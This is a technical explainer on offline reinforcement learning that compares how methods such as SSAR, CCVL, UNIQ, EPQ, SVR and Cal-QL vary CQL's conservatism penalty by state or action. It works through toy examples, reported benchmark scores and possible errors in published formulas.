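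Singh and colleagues tried α = 0.1 and α = 0.2 on these games. CQL did better with 0.1, ReDS beat CQL at both values, and raising α hurt ReDS less than CQL. All three findings would also follow if ReDS were simply CQL with half the weight. At the chosen temperature of 5, ρ nearly matches the drivers' behavior unless the advantages are large, and ReDS with α = 0.1 is then close to CQL with α = 0.05. The sweep did not include values below 0.1, although CQL had improved as α fell from 0.2 to 0.1.

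## Giving each state its own weight

ReDS changes which actions' values the penalty lowers but keeps one α for every state. A more direct remedy replaces α with a function α(s), so the penalty can be strong in the hallway and weak in the room. The two-state example showed that this helps only if the strong weight is applied in the right state, so the benefit depends on what the learner measures to set the weight. Some methods raise α(s) where the policy's actions differ from the recorded ones. Others raise it where there is reason to distrust the learner's value estimates.

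### The penalty as a measure of agreement

Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates*, raise the weight in states where the learned policy gives the recorded actions too little probability. Their method, selective state-adaptive regularisation (SSAR), works with both CQL and TD3+BC, and a short piece of algebra connects the two. Suppose the policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q):

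> π(a|s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σₐ′ exp Q(s, a′)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

> log Σₐ′ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) = −log π(a|s)

The left side is CQL's penalty for one record, and the right side is the loss that behavioural cloning minimises. Reducing CQL's penalty therefore makes the policy more likely to repeat the recorded actions, as does the imitation term in TD3+BC. In the maze, with a Q-value of 0.9 for the recorded action and 0.5 for each of the other three, the policy repeats the recorded action with probability 0.33, and both sides equal 1.10.

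The two losses match exactly only for a policy of this form. In practice, CQL trains a separate Gaussian policy to approximate it, and that policy's entropy weight may differ from the value of 1 that the standard penalty implies. The algebra is a good guide to what the penalty does, but the two losses are not interchangeable in an implementation.

### Updating the weight network

In SSAR, a small neural network outputs α(s), and training adjusts it to minimise

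> mean over records of ( log π(a|s) − C(s) ) · α(s)

where C(s) is a threshold. If a recorded action is more probable than the threshold, the bracket is positive and the update lowers α(s). If it is less probable, the update raises α(s). The threshold is the log-probability that the policy gives to an action n standard deviations from its mean. For a Gaussian policy over a one-dimensional action, the bracket works out as

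> ½ · ( n² − z² )

where z is the number of standard deviations between the recorded action and the policy's mean. The weight in a state falls when the recorded actions lie within n standard deviations of what the policy does there, and rises when they lie further out. (Some versions of CQL squash the Gaussian to keep actions within limits. The two sides then have different probabilities, and SSAR uses the lower one.)

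This is the Lagrangian version of CQL with a separate multiplier for every state. By the algebra above, −log π(a|s) is the gap that the Lagrangian version compares with its budget τ, and −C(s) takes the place of τ. A single multiplier responds only to the average gap, whereas the weight network lowers α(s) in states where the gap is below the budget and raises it where the gap is above.

The loss is linear in α(s) and has no minimum, so the weight keeps moving until the policy responds or the weight reaches a limit. Luo and colleagues keep α(s) between 0 and 1.5 times the original algorithm's weight, so SSAR can remove the penalty almost entirely but can strengthen it by only half. In the two-state example, the room needed a twentieth of the hallway's weight. The range includes both weights only if the original weight was already nearly strong enough for the hallway.

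### A threshold that widens during training

A larger n allows the policy to disagree more with the data. With one action dimension, a recorded action must have at least 61 per cent of the policy's peak probability density when n = 1, 1.1 per cent when n = 3, and 0.0004 per cent when n = 5.

Luo and colleagues start at n = 1, because an untrained policy is far from the data and its value estimates are unreliable. At first most brackets are negative and the weights rise. The program then raises n in equal steps towards a final value of 3 on most running tasks, 1.5 on expert datasets and 5 on AntMaze. It stops sooner if the average bracket over the data becomes positive. The user still chooses the final value for each group of datasets.

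### Leaving out poor actions

Agreement with all the data is a bad target when the drivers disagree. In the BEAR example, half the drivers steer left around the pillar (−1) and half steer right (+1). Suppose the learned policy steers right with a standard deviation of 0.5. The right turns then have z = 0 and the left turns have z = 4, so the average of z² is 8. At n = 1 the average bracket is −3.5 and the weight rises, although the policy only does what half the drivers did. At n = 3 the average bracket is +0.5 and the weight falls. Until the threshold widens, SSAR would act as a distribution constraint and pull the policy back towards the mixture of left and right turns.

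To avoid this, SSAR computes the brackets only on a subset of good records. If the policy's right turns are good and the subset contains only right turns, the average bracket is positive even at n = 1. Luo and colleagues choose the subset in three ways:

- For datasets of fairly even quality, they keep runs whose total return exceeds a threshold set by hand, such as 6,000 for halfcheetah-medium and 2,500 for hopper-medium in the CQL version.
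- For "replay" datasets, which record everything an agent did while learning, they first train IQL's two value networks and keep each record whose estimated advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is positive.
- For AntMaze, they keep the runs that reached the goal, because the number of records with positive advantage fluctuated too much there.

On the datasets of even quality, SSAR also applies the penalty only to the chosen records and trains the values elsewhere on the Bellman error alone. This would be dangerous on replay data, where the best runs visit only part of the state space and nothing would hold down the values in the rest. Selection by advantage spreads the chosen records more widely because it compares actions within a state. Luo and colleagues argue that it leaves at least one constrained action in every state. This is true where the recorded actions in a state differ in value, but in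 a state with a single record, a perfectly fitted V equals Q, so the advantage is zero and the record is not chosen.

Any error in the values also carries over to the advantage filter. IQL's V(s) is an expectile of the recorded Q-values, a kind of average that, at the 0.7 setting Luo and colleagues use, gives values above it a weight of 0.7 and values below it a weight of 0.3. In the room of the two-state example, the shortcut is worth 1 more than the other action, and V is 0.21 above the other action's value, so the filter keeps the hundred records of the shortcut. In the hallway, one faulty record makes hitting the wall look better than going forward by 3. V is 0.14 above the value of going forward, so the filter keeps the faulty record and drops the 49 good ones. A neural network might smooth out a single bad reward, but the filter doesn't adjust for how many records support an estimate.

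### The TD3+BC version

TD3+BC has no action probabilities, because its policy outputs a single action π(s). Luo and colleagues borrow a standard deviation from TD3, which adds random noise of size 0.1 to its actions when it explores online. Treating the policy as a Gaussian with that spread turns the weight update into

> mean over selected records of ( 0.01 · n² − (a − π(s))² ) · α(s)

so the weight falls when the policy's action is within 0.1 · n of the recorded one. The policy then maximises its normalised Q-value minus α(s) · (π(s) − a)². As in CQL, and unlike the factor k in ASPC, a larger number here means a tighter constraint.

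The weight network adds little to training time. On one graphics card, training time increased from 7.22 to 8.05 hours for CQL and from 2.25 to 2.69 hours for TD3+BC, not counting the extra IQL training for replay data.

### Offline scores

Luo and colleagues ran each method with four random seeds on 12 running datasets and six AntMaze datasets. The table gives the sum of the normalised scores.

| Algorithm | Tasks | Fixed weight | With SSAR |
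| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CQL | Running | 1030.4 | 1139.1 |
| CQL | AntMaze | 294.1 | 406.8 |
| TD3+BC | Running | 1000.8 | 1116.7 |
| TD3+BC | AntMaze | 131.8 | 276.0 |

For CQL on the running tasks, this is an average gain of 9 points per dataset, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals of the two totals are well apart. On AntMaze the average gain is 19 points, but the intervals overlap slightly. The running tasks with the most room for improvement gained most. For example, halfcheetah-medium rose from 47.1 to 63.9 and hopper-medium from 65.6 to 89.1, while walker2d-expert went from 110.1 to 110.2. With the three expert datasets excluded, SSAR raised CQL's average from 79.1 to 90.2. ASPC, which learns a single weight, gained about 6 points over nine running datasets.

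Almost half of the AntMaze gain comes from one dataset, umaze-diverse, where SSAR raised CQL's score from 27.8 to 80.2. Kumar and colleagues reported 84.0 there for plain CQL in 2020, so the low baseline may be partly due to the implementation or the dataset release. SSAR also differs from the baselines in using layer normalisation in its Q-networks, which limits overestimation by itself, and on AntMaze the CQL version adds an imitation term to the policy update. An ablation with a fixed weight did worse on the datasets Luo and colleagues tried, so the varying weight probably contributes to the gain, but it can't be credited with all of it.

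### From offline training to online practice

An offline policy often gets a period of further learning in the real environment. A constraint that was useful offline then slows the learner down, because it can now test its own actions. Luo and colleagues freeze the weight network at the end of offline training and shrink its output steadily:

> α_online(s) = max( 1 − N/400,000, 0 ) · α(s)

where N is the number of online steps so far. The published formula has "min" in place of "max". That would make the weight zero from the first step to the 400,000th and negative afterwards, which would reward the policy for leaving the data. The text describes a linear decline, which requires "max". The experiments ran for 250,000 steps, so the weights ended at three-eighths of their offline values. On the harder AntMaze tasks, the TD3+BC version kept its weights unchanged, because they were already small.

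After this practice, CQL with SSAR totalled 1278.4 on the running tasks and 494.3 on AntMaze, compared with 1068.4 and 405.5 for CQL with its usual weight. TD3+BC with SSAR scored 1218.6 on the running tasks and 389.2 on AntMaze, compared with 1064.5 and 112.8 for TD3+BC with its usual weight.

Part of the lead on the running tasks came from the choice of starting data. Luo and colleagues tried four ways to fill the online learner's memory and reported the best one for each group of tasks. On the running tasks, CQL with SSAR scored about 1279 when it started with only the high-return runs, and 1196.0, still well above plain CQL, when it started with the whole dataset. With no offline data at all, the CQL version scored 1190.1 on the running tasks and 444.3 on AntMaze. This matters for a hospital or company that may not keep its old records. The TD3+BC version fell to 199.1 on AntMaze without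 the old data.

### Letting the Q-values choose

FamO2O, introduced in *Train Once, Get a Family* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), is an earlier method for the same move from offline to online learning. It chooses the constraint strength that leads to the highest Q-value. The method starts from AWR's weighted imitation, in which a larger coefficient k (the inverse of the temperature) favors improving the policy over imitating the data. Offline, it trains one network that takes the state and a randomly drawn k as inputs, so the network represents a family of policies. A second network then maps each state to the k whose action has the highest estimated value.

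They also prove that a separate limit on the KL divergence in each state, if suitably chosen, allows at least as good a policy as one limit on the average divergence. The proof takes the best policy under the average limit and sets each state's limit to that policy's divergence in that state. It does not show how a learner could find better limits from a log.

Choosing k by its Q-value is risky offline. In the hallway, the estimate for hitting the wall is too high, so the second network would choose the boldest policy there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk but report that it is small if the range of k excludes extreme values. Online practice also helps, since a robot that hits the wall can correct its estimate. Over 15 datasets and six seeds, FamO2O raised the total score after fine-tuning from 1146.9 to 1250.3 for IQL and from 773.0 to 958.6 for AWAC, an earlier method based on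 the same weighted imitation. Luo and colleagues ran a CQL version of FamO2O on the 12 running datasets, where it scored 1178.3, 100 points below SSAR.

### Counting records

A learner can also set the weight from the number of records, which in the two-state example is the clearest sign of which estimate to trust. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do so with the weight

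> α(s) = α · √( log(1/δ) / n(s) )

where n(s) is the number of records in state s and δ is the chance of overestimation that the user accepts. The factor 1/√n(s) is the one in Theorem 3.2, but here each state gets the factor that its own data call for. The matching proof still needs an α above a maximum over all states, but that maximum now depends only on the policy's distance from the data and no longer on the counts.

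In the two-state example, the hallway has 50 records and the room has 1,000, so the hallway's weight is 4.5 times the room's. If the room's weight is 0.05, the robot always takes the shortcut, hits the wall 15 per cent of the time and earns 0.70. That is less than the 0.90 from the hand-picked weights but far more than the 0.06 from the best single weight. The gain depends on the state with fewer records also being the one with the wrong estimate.

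States don't repeat in large state spaces, so they can't be counted. Hong and colleagues instead estimate 1/n(s) from the features in the last layer of the Q-network, as φ(s)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(s), where φ(s) is the feature vector of the state and Φ stacks the vectors of all recorded states. The estimate is small for states that resemble many recorded ones. In their tests, a similar estimate for state-action pairs did not separate recorded actions from unrecorded ones, so they based the weight on the state alone.

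### Choosing the level of caution at run time

The same method, confidence-conditioned value learning (CCVL), also postpones the choice of δ. The Q-network takes δ as an extra input, and Q(s, a, δ) estimates the largest lower bound on the true value that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Lowering δ from 0.5 to 0.05 roughly doubles the penalty weight. During training, the program draws δ at random, then draws several pairs of smaller values, δ₁ for the penalty weight and δ₂ for the next state's value in the backup. It takes a gradient step on the pair with the largest loss.

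When the trained policy acts, it draws its next δ with probabilities based on how well each δ has predicted the rewards and values so far. The published formula makes the probability of a δ proportional to its total squared error, which would favour the worst predictor. But Hong and colleagues describe the rule as a stand-in for a likelihood, so the probability must fall as the error grows.

The first test of CCVL used an 8 × 8 grid with walls and lava. The agent slipped in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time in the training log but only 15 per cent in the test, so short routes past the lava were safer than they had been in the log. With α at 0.2 or above, CQL kept to the long route that was common in the log. CCVL became less cautious over ten attempts and found the short one.

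The Atari tests covered 17 games and three datasets: random samples of 1 and 5 per cent of an online agent's records, and the first 10 per cent of those records. A score of 100 matches the performance of a standard Q-learning agent trained online. The middle column of results uses the count-based weight with one fixed δ.

| Data | CQL | CCVL, fixed δ | CCVL, δ chosen at run time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
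| 1 per cent | 56.9 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
| 5 per cent | 105.7 | 105.9 | 110.1 |
| First 10 per cent | 65.8 | 64.7 | 77.8 |

With a fixed δ, the count-based weight scored the same as CQL's constant weight on all three datasets. This comparison isolates the effect of a weight that varies with coverage better than most. The weight may not have helped because the estimated counts are crude for images, or because CQL's penalty already varies enough between states in these games. Choosing δ at run time did improve scores, but the gain is clearly larger than the noise only on the last dataset.

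Hong and colleagues also trained the network to learn upper bounds for use in online training. The agent picks the action with the highest upper bound among those whose lower bound is not too low. After online training on five games, this version had the best score on four. On Asterix, its score rose from 25.9 to 159.5, while CQL's rose from 18.6 to 52.7.

### Disagreement between value networks

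Where counting is hard, a learner can train several networks on the same data and see how far apart their answers are. UNIQ, by Upadhyay, applies this idea to IQL instead of CQL, so the quantity that varies by state is IQL's expectile, written τ(s). An expectile of 0.5 is the ordinary average, and higher settings move V(s) towards the best recorded action. In the room, where one driver in ten took a shortcut worth 1 more, V is 0.1 above the worse action at an expectile of 0.5 and 0.5 above it at 0.9. A low expectile is therefore the cautious choice. UNIQ sets it in four steps:

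1. Train three value networks at an expectile of 0.7 and measure their standard deviation, σ(s), in each state. (Further networks at 0.5 and 0.9 serve as diagnostics.)
2. Set aside a fifth of the data, compute the size of the Bellman error on each of its records, and find the value q that 90 per cent of these errors do not exceed. Repeat this every 5,000 training steps.
3. Divide to get u(s) = σ(s)/q.
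4. Set τ(s) = 0.5 + (τmax − 0.5) · sigmoid(−5 · (u(s) − 1)), where τmax is 0.90 or 0.95.

With τmax = 0.9, the expectile is about 0.90 where the networks agree perfectly, 0.70 where u = 1 and 0.50 where u = 2.

Step 2 is split conformal prediction, which guarantees that a new error from the same source will stay below q at least 90 per cent of the time, however the errors are distributed. This guarantee does not apply to σ(s), which is a different quantity from the Bellman error. Upadhyay accepts that q only puts σ on a common scale across tasks and guarantees nothing about any particular state.

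UNIQ also lowers the value of the next state in each backup by κ · σ, where κ is a constant. In the main description of the algorithm, no other part of the scheme affects the backups. The expectile τ(s) affects only a separate V that the program subtracts from Q when it weights the recorded actions for imitation. Changing V in a state multiplies all of that state's weights by the same factor, so a tabular policy would stay the same there. An appendix gives another version, in which τ(s) multiplies the expectile of every value network and so changes the backups. It is unclear from the results which version the program used.

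UNIQ averaged 85.2 over nine running datasets and three seeds, against 81.6 for IQL and 78.3 for CQL. It beat IQL on all nine datasets, most clearly on hopper-medium (75.6 against 67.5) and walker2d-medium-replay (89.4 against 82.2). Upadhyay acknowledges that the gains on halfcheetah were only 0.1 to 1.5 points and that UNIQ's average is below those of ReBRAC (89.7) and EDAC (92.9). On hopper-medium-replay, the score also stayed low for about 700,000 of the million training steps before it recovered.

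The largest reported weakness is that the method, though meant to adapt its penalty to each state, still relies on a constant, κ. Upadhyay had to choose κ separately for each task, using 0 for two datasets and 0.5 for the other seven. In tests with one seed, hopper-medium-replay scored 58.1 with κ = 0 and 13.7 with κ = 1.

The same tests undercut the claim that setting κ per task beats any uniform value. The full method averages 59.4 over four datasets, but its scores on three of them match those for κ = 1, although the stated setting there is 0.5. With the stated settings, the average would be about 57.2, slightly below the 57.7 for κ = 0 everywhere. A version with one value network per level, which has no disagreement to measure and so no adaptation, averaged 59.1. The tests also score hopper-medium-replay at 59.3, against 101.6 in the main results. If both figures came from the same runs,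 the other two seeds would have to average 123, which is higher than any method in the comparison scored on hopper. The tests probably used different or shorter runs, so they are little help in explaining why the main results are good.

### Distance from the recorded actions

A network can also learn directly what recorded actions look like. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhou, Luo and Huang, 2026) uses a Morse network, which gives every state-action pair a score M between 0 and 1. The network takes a state and an action as input and outputs a reconstruction of the action. M falls from 1 towards 0 as the reconstruction gets further from the input action. Training raises M on recorded pairs and lowers it on random actions, so a low score marks an action unlike those in the data.

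The simplest weight would be (1 − M) · α₀, where α₀ is the largest weight allowed. Most scores turned out to be high, which made this weight too small nearly everywhere. Zhou and colleagues therefore print a curved version:

> α(s, a) = α₀ · (1 − M)^σ · exp( M/(c · μ) )

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of M over the dataset, and c is a setting that controls the slope. The weight depends on both the state and the action the policy samples, so two actions in the same hallway can get different penalties.

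The printed formula does not match its description in the text. Zhou and colleagues want a strong penalty for low scores and say that a larger c strengthens it. The formula has both properties if the exponent has a minus sign. The table illustrates α(s, a)/α₀ with the made-up values μ = 0.8, σ = 0.2 and c = 1.

| Morse score M | As printed | With a minus sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
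| 0.5 | 1.63 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 1.97 | 0.27 |
| 0.95 | 1.80 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

As printed, the weight is almost twice as large for typical recorded actions as for the strangest ones, which would be the opposite of what was intended. The error is probably only in the paper and not in the program, which would otherwise penalise the wrong actions.

The method, when added to CQL, averaged 91.4 on nine running datasets and 75.8 on six AntMaze datasets, against 79.1 and 49.0 for CQL, over five seeds. These scores are not purely offline, because during training the method can query up to 90,000 times which of two actions is better in a given state. It then raises the value of the preferred action instead of the recorded one. The answers come from the Q-function of a stronger policy, which Zhou and colleagues trained with an algorithm that includes online practice. They also use the Morse score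 to rule out queries about actions too far from the data. The gain over CQL therefore combines the effects of this outside advice and the varying weight, and the advice alone could account for much of it.

### Uncertainty about a patient

The most practical test so far is in mechanical ventilation, where a wrong setting can injure the lungs. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a version of CQL called T-CQL on the records of 11,585 intensive-care patients, about 994,000 hours in total. Every two hours, the policy chooses one of 13,440 combinations of five ventilator settings, such as the oxygen fraction and the breathing rate. The reward is +1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −1 otherwise, with smaller rewards along the way for a lower severity score and a lower driving pressure, a measure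 of strain on the lungs.

T-CQL feeds the patient's recent history through a Transformer, a neural network for sequences, and sets the weight to

> α(s) = α₀ · exp( β · u(s) )

Here β is a fixed positive scale. A small extra output layer turns each time step of the history into one number, and u is the variance of those numbers. With β = 1, a state with u = 2 gets 7.4 times the base weight. Since a variance is never negative, α(s) never falls below α₀. To leave the policy free where the data are rich, the user therefore has to set α₀ low and rely on u to raise the weight in states where a low weight is dangerous.

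It is doubtful that u can do this. It measures how much the network's representation of a patient's history varies over time, so a rare but stable patient can get a low value. The training objective also doesn't tie u to the size of the errors in Q. The penalty that α(s) multiplies is never negative, because the smooth maximum of the Q-values is at least as large as the recorded action's value. Gradient descent can therefore always reduce the printed loss by shrinking u, which pushes every weight towards α₀. If the program blocks this gradient, the extra layer never trains.

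Yu and colleagues first evaluated the policies with the usual method, fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a new Q-function on the patient records to predict the return of a fixed policy. The predicted returns were 0.87 for T-CQL, 0.79 for CQL and 0.46 for the clinicians. The team then ran the policies on 98 digital twins, which are simulated patients that a model of the heart and lungs generates from hospital data. They measured how often each policy kept blood oxygen, carbon dioxide and airway pressure all within safe limits.

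| Policy | All limits met | Driving pressure reduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians | 43.9% | 37.8% |
| CQL | 34.7% | 33.7% |
| T-CQL | 48.0% | 44.9% |

The simulation reversed the ranking of CQL and the clinicians, which suggests that scores computed from records alone can be unreliable. T-CQL ranked first in both evaluations. But the simulation had only 98 patients, so T-CQL's lead on the safety limits was about four patients over the clinicians and about 13 over CQL. Yu and colleagues did not test T-CQL with a constant weight, so its lead over CQL may come from the Transformer's use of patient history, or from an added loss that keeps the Q-values steady when one time step is missing.

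## Changing which actions are penalised and how far

A weight α(s) scales the penalty on every action in a state by the same factor. In the room, a low weight reduces the penalty on the shortcut, which a hundred drivers took, but also on actions that nobody took. Some researchers therefore think the problem is penalising actions that the data support, and they want the penalty to depend on the action as well as the state.

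Mao, Zhang and colleagues make this case in *Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* by analysing tabular CQL. Once the policy has settled on the best recorded action, CQL lowers that action's value and raises the values of worse recorded actions. It lowers the values of unrecorded actions only if the policy sometimes takes them, so the rest keep their existing values, even if those are far too high.

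Yeom, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed the problem with recorded actions on a pendulum whose only action is a torque between −2 and 2. When the data covered all torques evenly and the policy preferred torques near 0, CQL's estimates were too low near 0 and too high elsewhere, and the error grew with α. The same happened when the recorded torques clustered around −1 and +1 and the policy kept to +1. A penalty was useful only when the policy chose torques near 0, between the clusters.

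### Giving back part of the penalty

An early remedy keeps CQL's penalty and refunds some of it. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the push-up term by 1 + δ(s), where the baseline δ(s) equals the divergence DCQL(s) or a cap Δ, whichever is smaller. The one-step result becomes

> Qₖ₊₁(s, a) = BQₖ(s, a) − α · ( π(a|s)/πβ(a|s) − 1 − δ(s) )

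The average penalty over the policy's actions in a state is now α times the amount by which DCQL(s) exceeds Δ, or zero if DCQL(s) does not exceed Δ.

The baseline adds the same amount to the value of every action in the state. If the policy always takes the shortcut, CQL lowers the shortcut's value by 9α and raises the other action's by α. With Δ = 5, the changes are −4α and +6α, so the shortcut still loses 10α relative to the other action. The baseline raises the estimated value of entering the room, but it doesn't change how the two actions compare once the robot is inside.

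It also weakens the guarantee that estimates are low. The α needed for this is now proportional to 1/(√n(s) · (DCQL(s) − δ(s))), so no finite α is enough wherever the policy is within the cap.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues replaced δ(s) with a constant because this made training more stable. Where the policy matches the data, a constant δ adds αδ to the value at every backup, and the additions build up to αδ/(1 − γ), or 100αδ when γ = 0.99. This probably explains why, on two datasets, the Q-values grew towards infinity and the return fell to about zero with a large δ, while a small δ left the policy too conservative.

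Their method also groups similar records by clustering and gives small groups more weight in training. In a mixture of 900,000 random and 100,000 expert records, two clusters separated the two sources almost perfectly. As the share of random records rose from 50 to 90 per cent, CQL's scores fell faster than their method's on halfcheetah and walker2d. The extra weight on the rare expert records could explain this difference even if the baseline had no effect.

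### Target values for untested actions

Mildly Conservative Q-learning (MCQ) drops the ratio π/πβ. It applies the ordinary backup to recorded actions. When the policy proposes an action missing from the data, MCQ trains that action's Q-value towards a pseudo-value, the highest Q-value among several actions drawn from a fitted model of the behaviour policy. In cell 3 of the corridor, the network's estimate for stepping into the wall was 1.3, while the drivers' forward step was worth 0.81. MCQ pulls the 1.3 down to 0.81, so the forward step in cell 4 gets its correct value of 0.729. The estimate for the wall is still slightly too high, but it no longer inflates the backup.

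This works only if the model of the behaviour policy is accurate. If the model sometimes produces a step into the wall, the highest value among its samples is again 1.3, and the pseudo-value keeps the error.

Supported Value Regularization (SVR), the method of Mao and colleagues, pulls untested actions down to the lowest value possible, Qmin, which is the smallest reward divided by 1 − γ. It finds these actions by subtraction. Let u be a distribution that gives every possible action some probability, and let f(a) be the squared distance between Q(s, a) and Qmin. The penalty is

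> α · ( Eu[ f(a) ] − Eπβ[ ( u(a|s)/πβ(a|s) ) · f(a) ] )

Suppose the hallway has four actions and u gives each a probability of 0.25. The drivers went forward 98 per cent of the time, hit the wall 2 per cent of the time and never took the other two actions. The second average is 0.98 × (0.25/0.98) · f(forward) + 0.02 × (0.25/0.02) · f(wall). The drivers' probabilities cancel, which leaves 0.25 · f(forward) + 0.25 · f(wall). Subtracting this from the first average leaves only the two actions that nobody took, so a recorded action is not penalised, however rare it is.

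Mao and colleagues prove that, with a table of values and exact backups, SVR improves the policy in every round until the policy is the best one that uses only recorded actions. They tested this in a small maze with a log of 10,000 random steps, from which they had removed all rightward moves in one corner. SVR reached the best policy that uses only recorded actions, while CQL avoided overestimation but performed poorly because most of the recorded actions were bad.

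Real backups are not exact, which matters in the two-state example. Hitting the wall is a recorded action, so neither MCQ nor SVR would penalise it. The robot would take the shortcut and hit the wall every time, for a total of −1, the same as with no penalty.

SVR also needs the behaviour policy's density, though only at recorded actions, where a model is more likely to be accurate. Mao and colleagues model this density with a single Gaussian. In the pillar example, suppose the left and right turns each have a spread of 0.1. The true density at +1 is about 2.0, but a single Gaussian fitted to both groups gives 0.24. The subtraction is then about eight times too large, and the loss rewards a high value for turning right. With a large enough α, that value would rise without limit.

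### Shrinking the penalty where the data are dense

Exclusively Penalized Q-learning (EPQ), from Yeom and colleagues, keeps CQL's correction but multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1. The user sets a threshold τ on the logarithm of the behaviour policy's density. With t = exp(τ), the factor is

> f(s) = average over the policy's actions of min( 1, t/πβ(a|s) )

and the correction is α · f(s) · (π/πβ − 1). An action at or below the threshold contributes 1 to the average, and an action ten times as common as the threshold contributes 0.1. With t = 0.02, the two-state example gives these contributions:

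| State | Action | Probability in the data | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room | shortcut | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Room | other action | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Hallway | hit the wall | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Hallway | go forward | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The factor cuts CQL's penalty to a fifth for a policy that always takes the shortcut and leaves it unchanged for one that always hits the wall. This allows a larger α. With α = 0.25, the effective weight in the room is at most 0.05, so the robot always takes the shortcut. In the hallway, the factor depends on how often the policy hits the wall. If the learner recomputes the factor as the policy changes, the probability of hitting the wall settles at 0.35 and the factor at 0.36. The robot then earns 0.31 on average, compared with 0.06 for the best single weight.

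It still hits the wall more often than under plain CQL with the same α (0.35 against 0.14), because f(s) is an average over the policy's actions and applies equally to every action in the state. If the policy mostly goes forward, f(s) is low, which also weakens the penalty on hitting the wall.

The result depends heavily on the threshold t. With t = 0.05, the robot always takes the shortcut only if α is at most 0.1. At α = 0.1, the wall probability is 0.54 and the robot loses 0.08 on average.

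EPQ estimates the density with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct the recorded actions. If the autoencoder estimated the wall's probability as 0.1 instead of 0.02, the wall's contribution would fall from 1 to 0.2 and the robot would lose most of its protection. Underestimating the density makes EPQ behave more like CQL, which is the safer error.

A second change replaces πβ in the ratio with a distribution proportional to πβ · exp(Q), which gives more weight to recorded actions with higher estimated values, much as the reweighting behind ReDS does. This cuts the average of the ratio term from 9 to 3.3 for a policy that always takes the shortcut, and from 49 to 2.4 for one that always hits the wall. The second drop is larger because the faulty estimate makes the wall look like the better action. The program uses the returns of recorded runs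 in place of Q, so a corrupted reward would have a similar effect. On three running datasets, EPQ beat CQL even without this change, which clearly helped only on halfcheetah-medium.

Yeom and colleagues chose the threshold separately for each dataset. On halfcheetah-medium, where EPQ scored 67.3 to CQL's 44.0, the threshold was a density of about 10⁻¹⁸. Nearly any action the policy tries is likely to have a higher density than that, so EPQ probably scored higher because it removed almost all of the penalty.

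### Two learned weights for every action

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *ACL-QL*, go further and give each state-action pair its own weights. A neural network outputs wμ(s, a), which multiplies the push-down term, and wβ(s, a), which multiplies the push-up term. The one-step result is

> Qₖ₊₁(s, a) = BQₖ(s, a) − ( wμ(s, a) · π(a|s)/πβ(a|s) − wβ(s, a) )

With both weights equal to α, this is CQL. Wu and colleagues want each value to lie below the ordinary backup but above CQL's estimate, which requires

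> 0 < wμ · π/πβ − wβ < α · ( π/πβ − 1 )

If the policy takes the shortcut with probability 0.9, the ratio is 9 and CQL subtracts 8α. The weights wμ = α/2 and wβ = α subtract 3.5α, which is within the range. For the other action, the ratio is 0.11 and the upper limit is −0.89α. No weights can meet both conditions there, because CQL raises the action's value and so its estimate is above the ordinary one. The conditions make sense only for actions that the policy takes more often than the drivers did.

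Training turns each condition into a loss that is zero when the condition holds by at least a margin that depends on a quality score m between 0 and 1. For a recorded action, m is the average of the immediate reward and the return from the rest of the run, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For an unrecorded action, m is the score of the recorded action in the same state, minus an amount that grows with the distance between the two actions. The loss pushes values well above CQL's when m is high and well below the ordinary backup when m is low.

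A further term, the monotonicity loss, ties the weights to the quality scores. For pairs of recorded actions, it penalises the squared mismatch between the difference in their wβ and the difference in their scores, so better actions get a stronger push up. For pairs of unrecorded actions it reverses the sign, so better actions get a weaker push down. Both comparisons use a softmax to put weights and scores on the same scale.

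The program does not enforce the range as stated. Some probabilities were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so Wu and colleagues replaced each probability p with ln p + 1, which is negative whenever p is below 0.37. For the shortcut, ignoring the margin, the condition wμ · 0.9 > wβ · 0.1 becomes wμ · 0.89 > −1.30 · wβ, which holds for any positive weights.

ACL-QL's average Q-values ended up in the intended range on all four halfcheetah datasets. On halfcheetah-medium, the average was 694 for ACL-QL, 273 for CQL with α = 10 and 1,569 for SAC without a penalty. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, the two range losses alone gave a score of 42.6 and the monotonicity loss alone gave 41.6, but all three together gave 84.2. Adding a term that keeps the weights positive raised the score to 87.4.

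ACL-QL scores the quality of actions from the recorded rewards, so the hallway's faulty record would score high and have its value pushed up more strongly, while a good action in an otherwise poor run would score low. The losses also model the behaviour policy as a single Gaussian, which in the pillar example peaks where nobody drove.

### The drivers' value as a reference

Cal-QL limits how far CQL can push a value down. It replaces Q(s, a) in the push-down term with the larger of Q(s, a) and a floor, an estimate of the drivers' average return from that state. Once Q(s, a) falls below the floor, lowering it further doesn't reduce the term, so the pushing stops. In the open hall, the direct route to the exit was worth 0.656, and CQL with α = 0.05 lowered that value by 0.61. If the floor at that cell were 0.3, Cal-QL would stop pushing the value down at 0.3.

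Cal-QL is meant for learners that continue training in the real environment. Plain CQL can leave the learned values so low that even mediocre new experience looks better than anything learned offline, and the policy may then abandon good behaviour. The floor prevents this by keeping the learned values at least as high as those of the drivers' own policy.

The floor varies by state but not by action. It requires an estimate of the drivers' value, which usually comes from the returns in the log. If the estimate is too low, the method behaves like CQL. If it is too high, the penalty stops lowering values too early. In the hallway, the corrupted reward would raise the floor for the record that needs the penalty.

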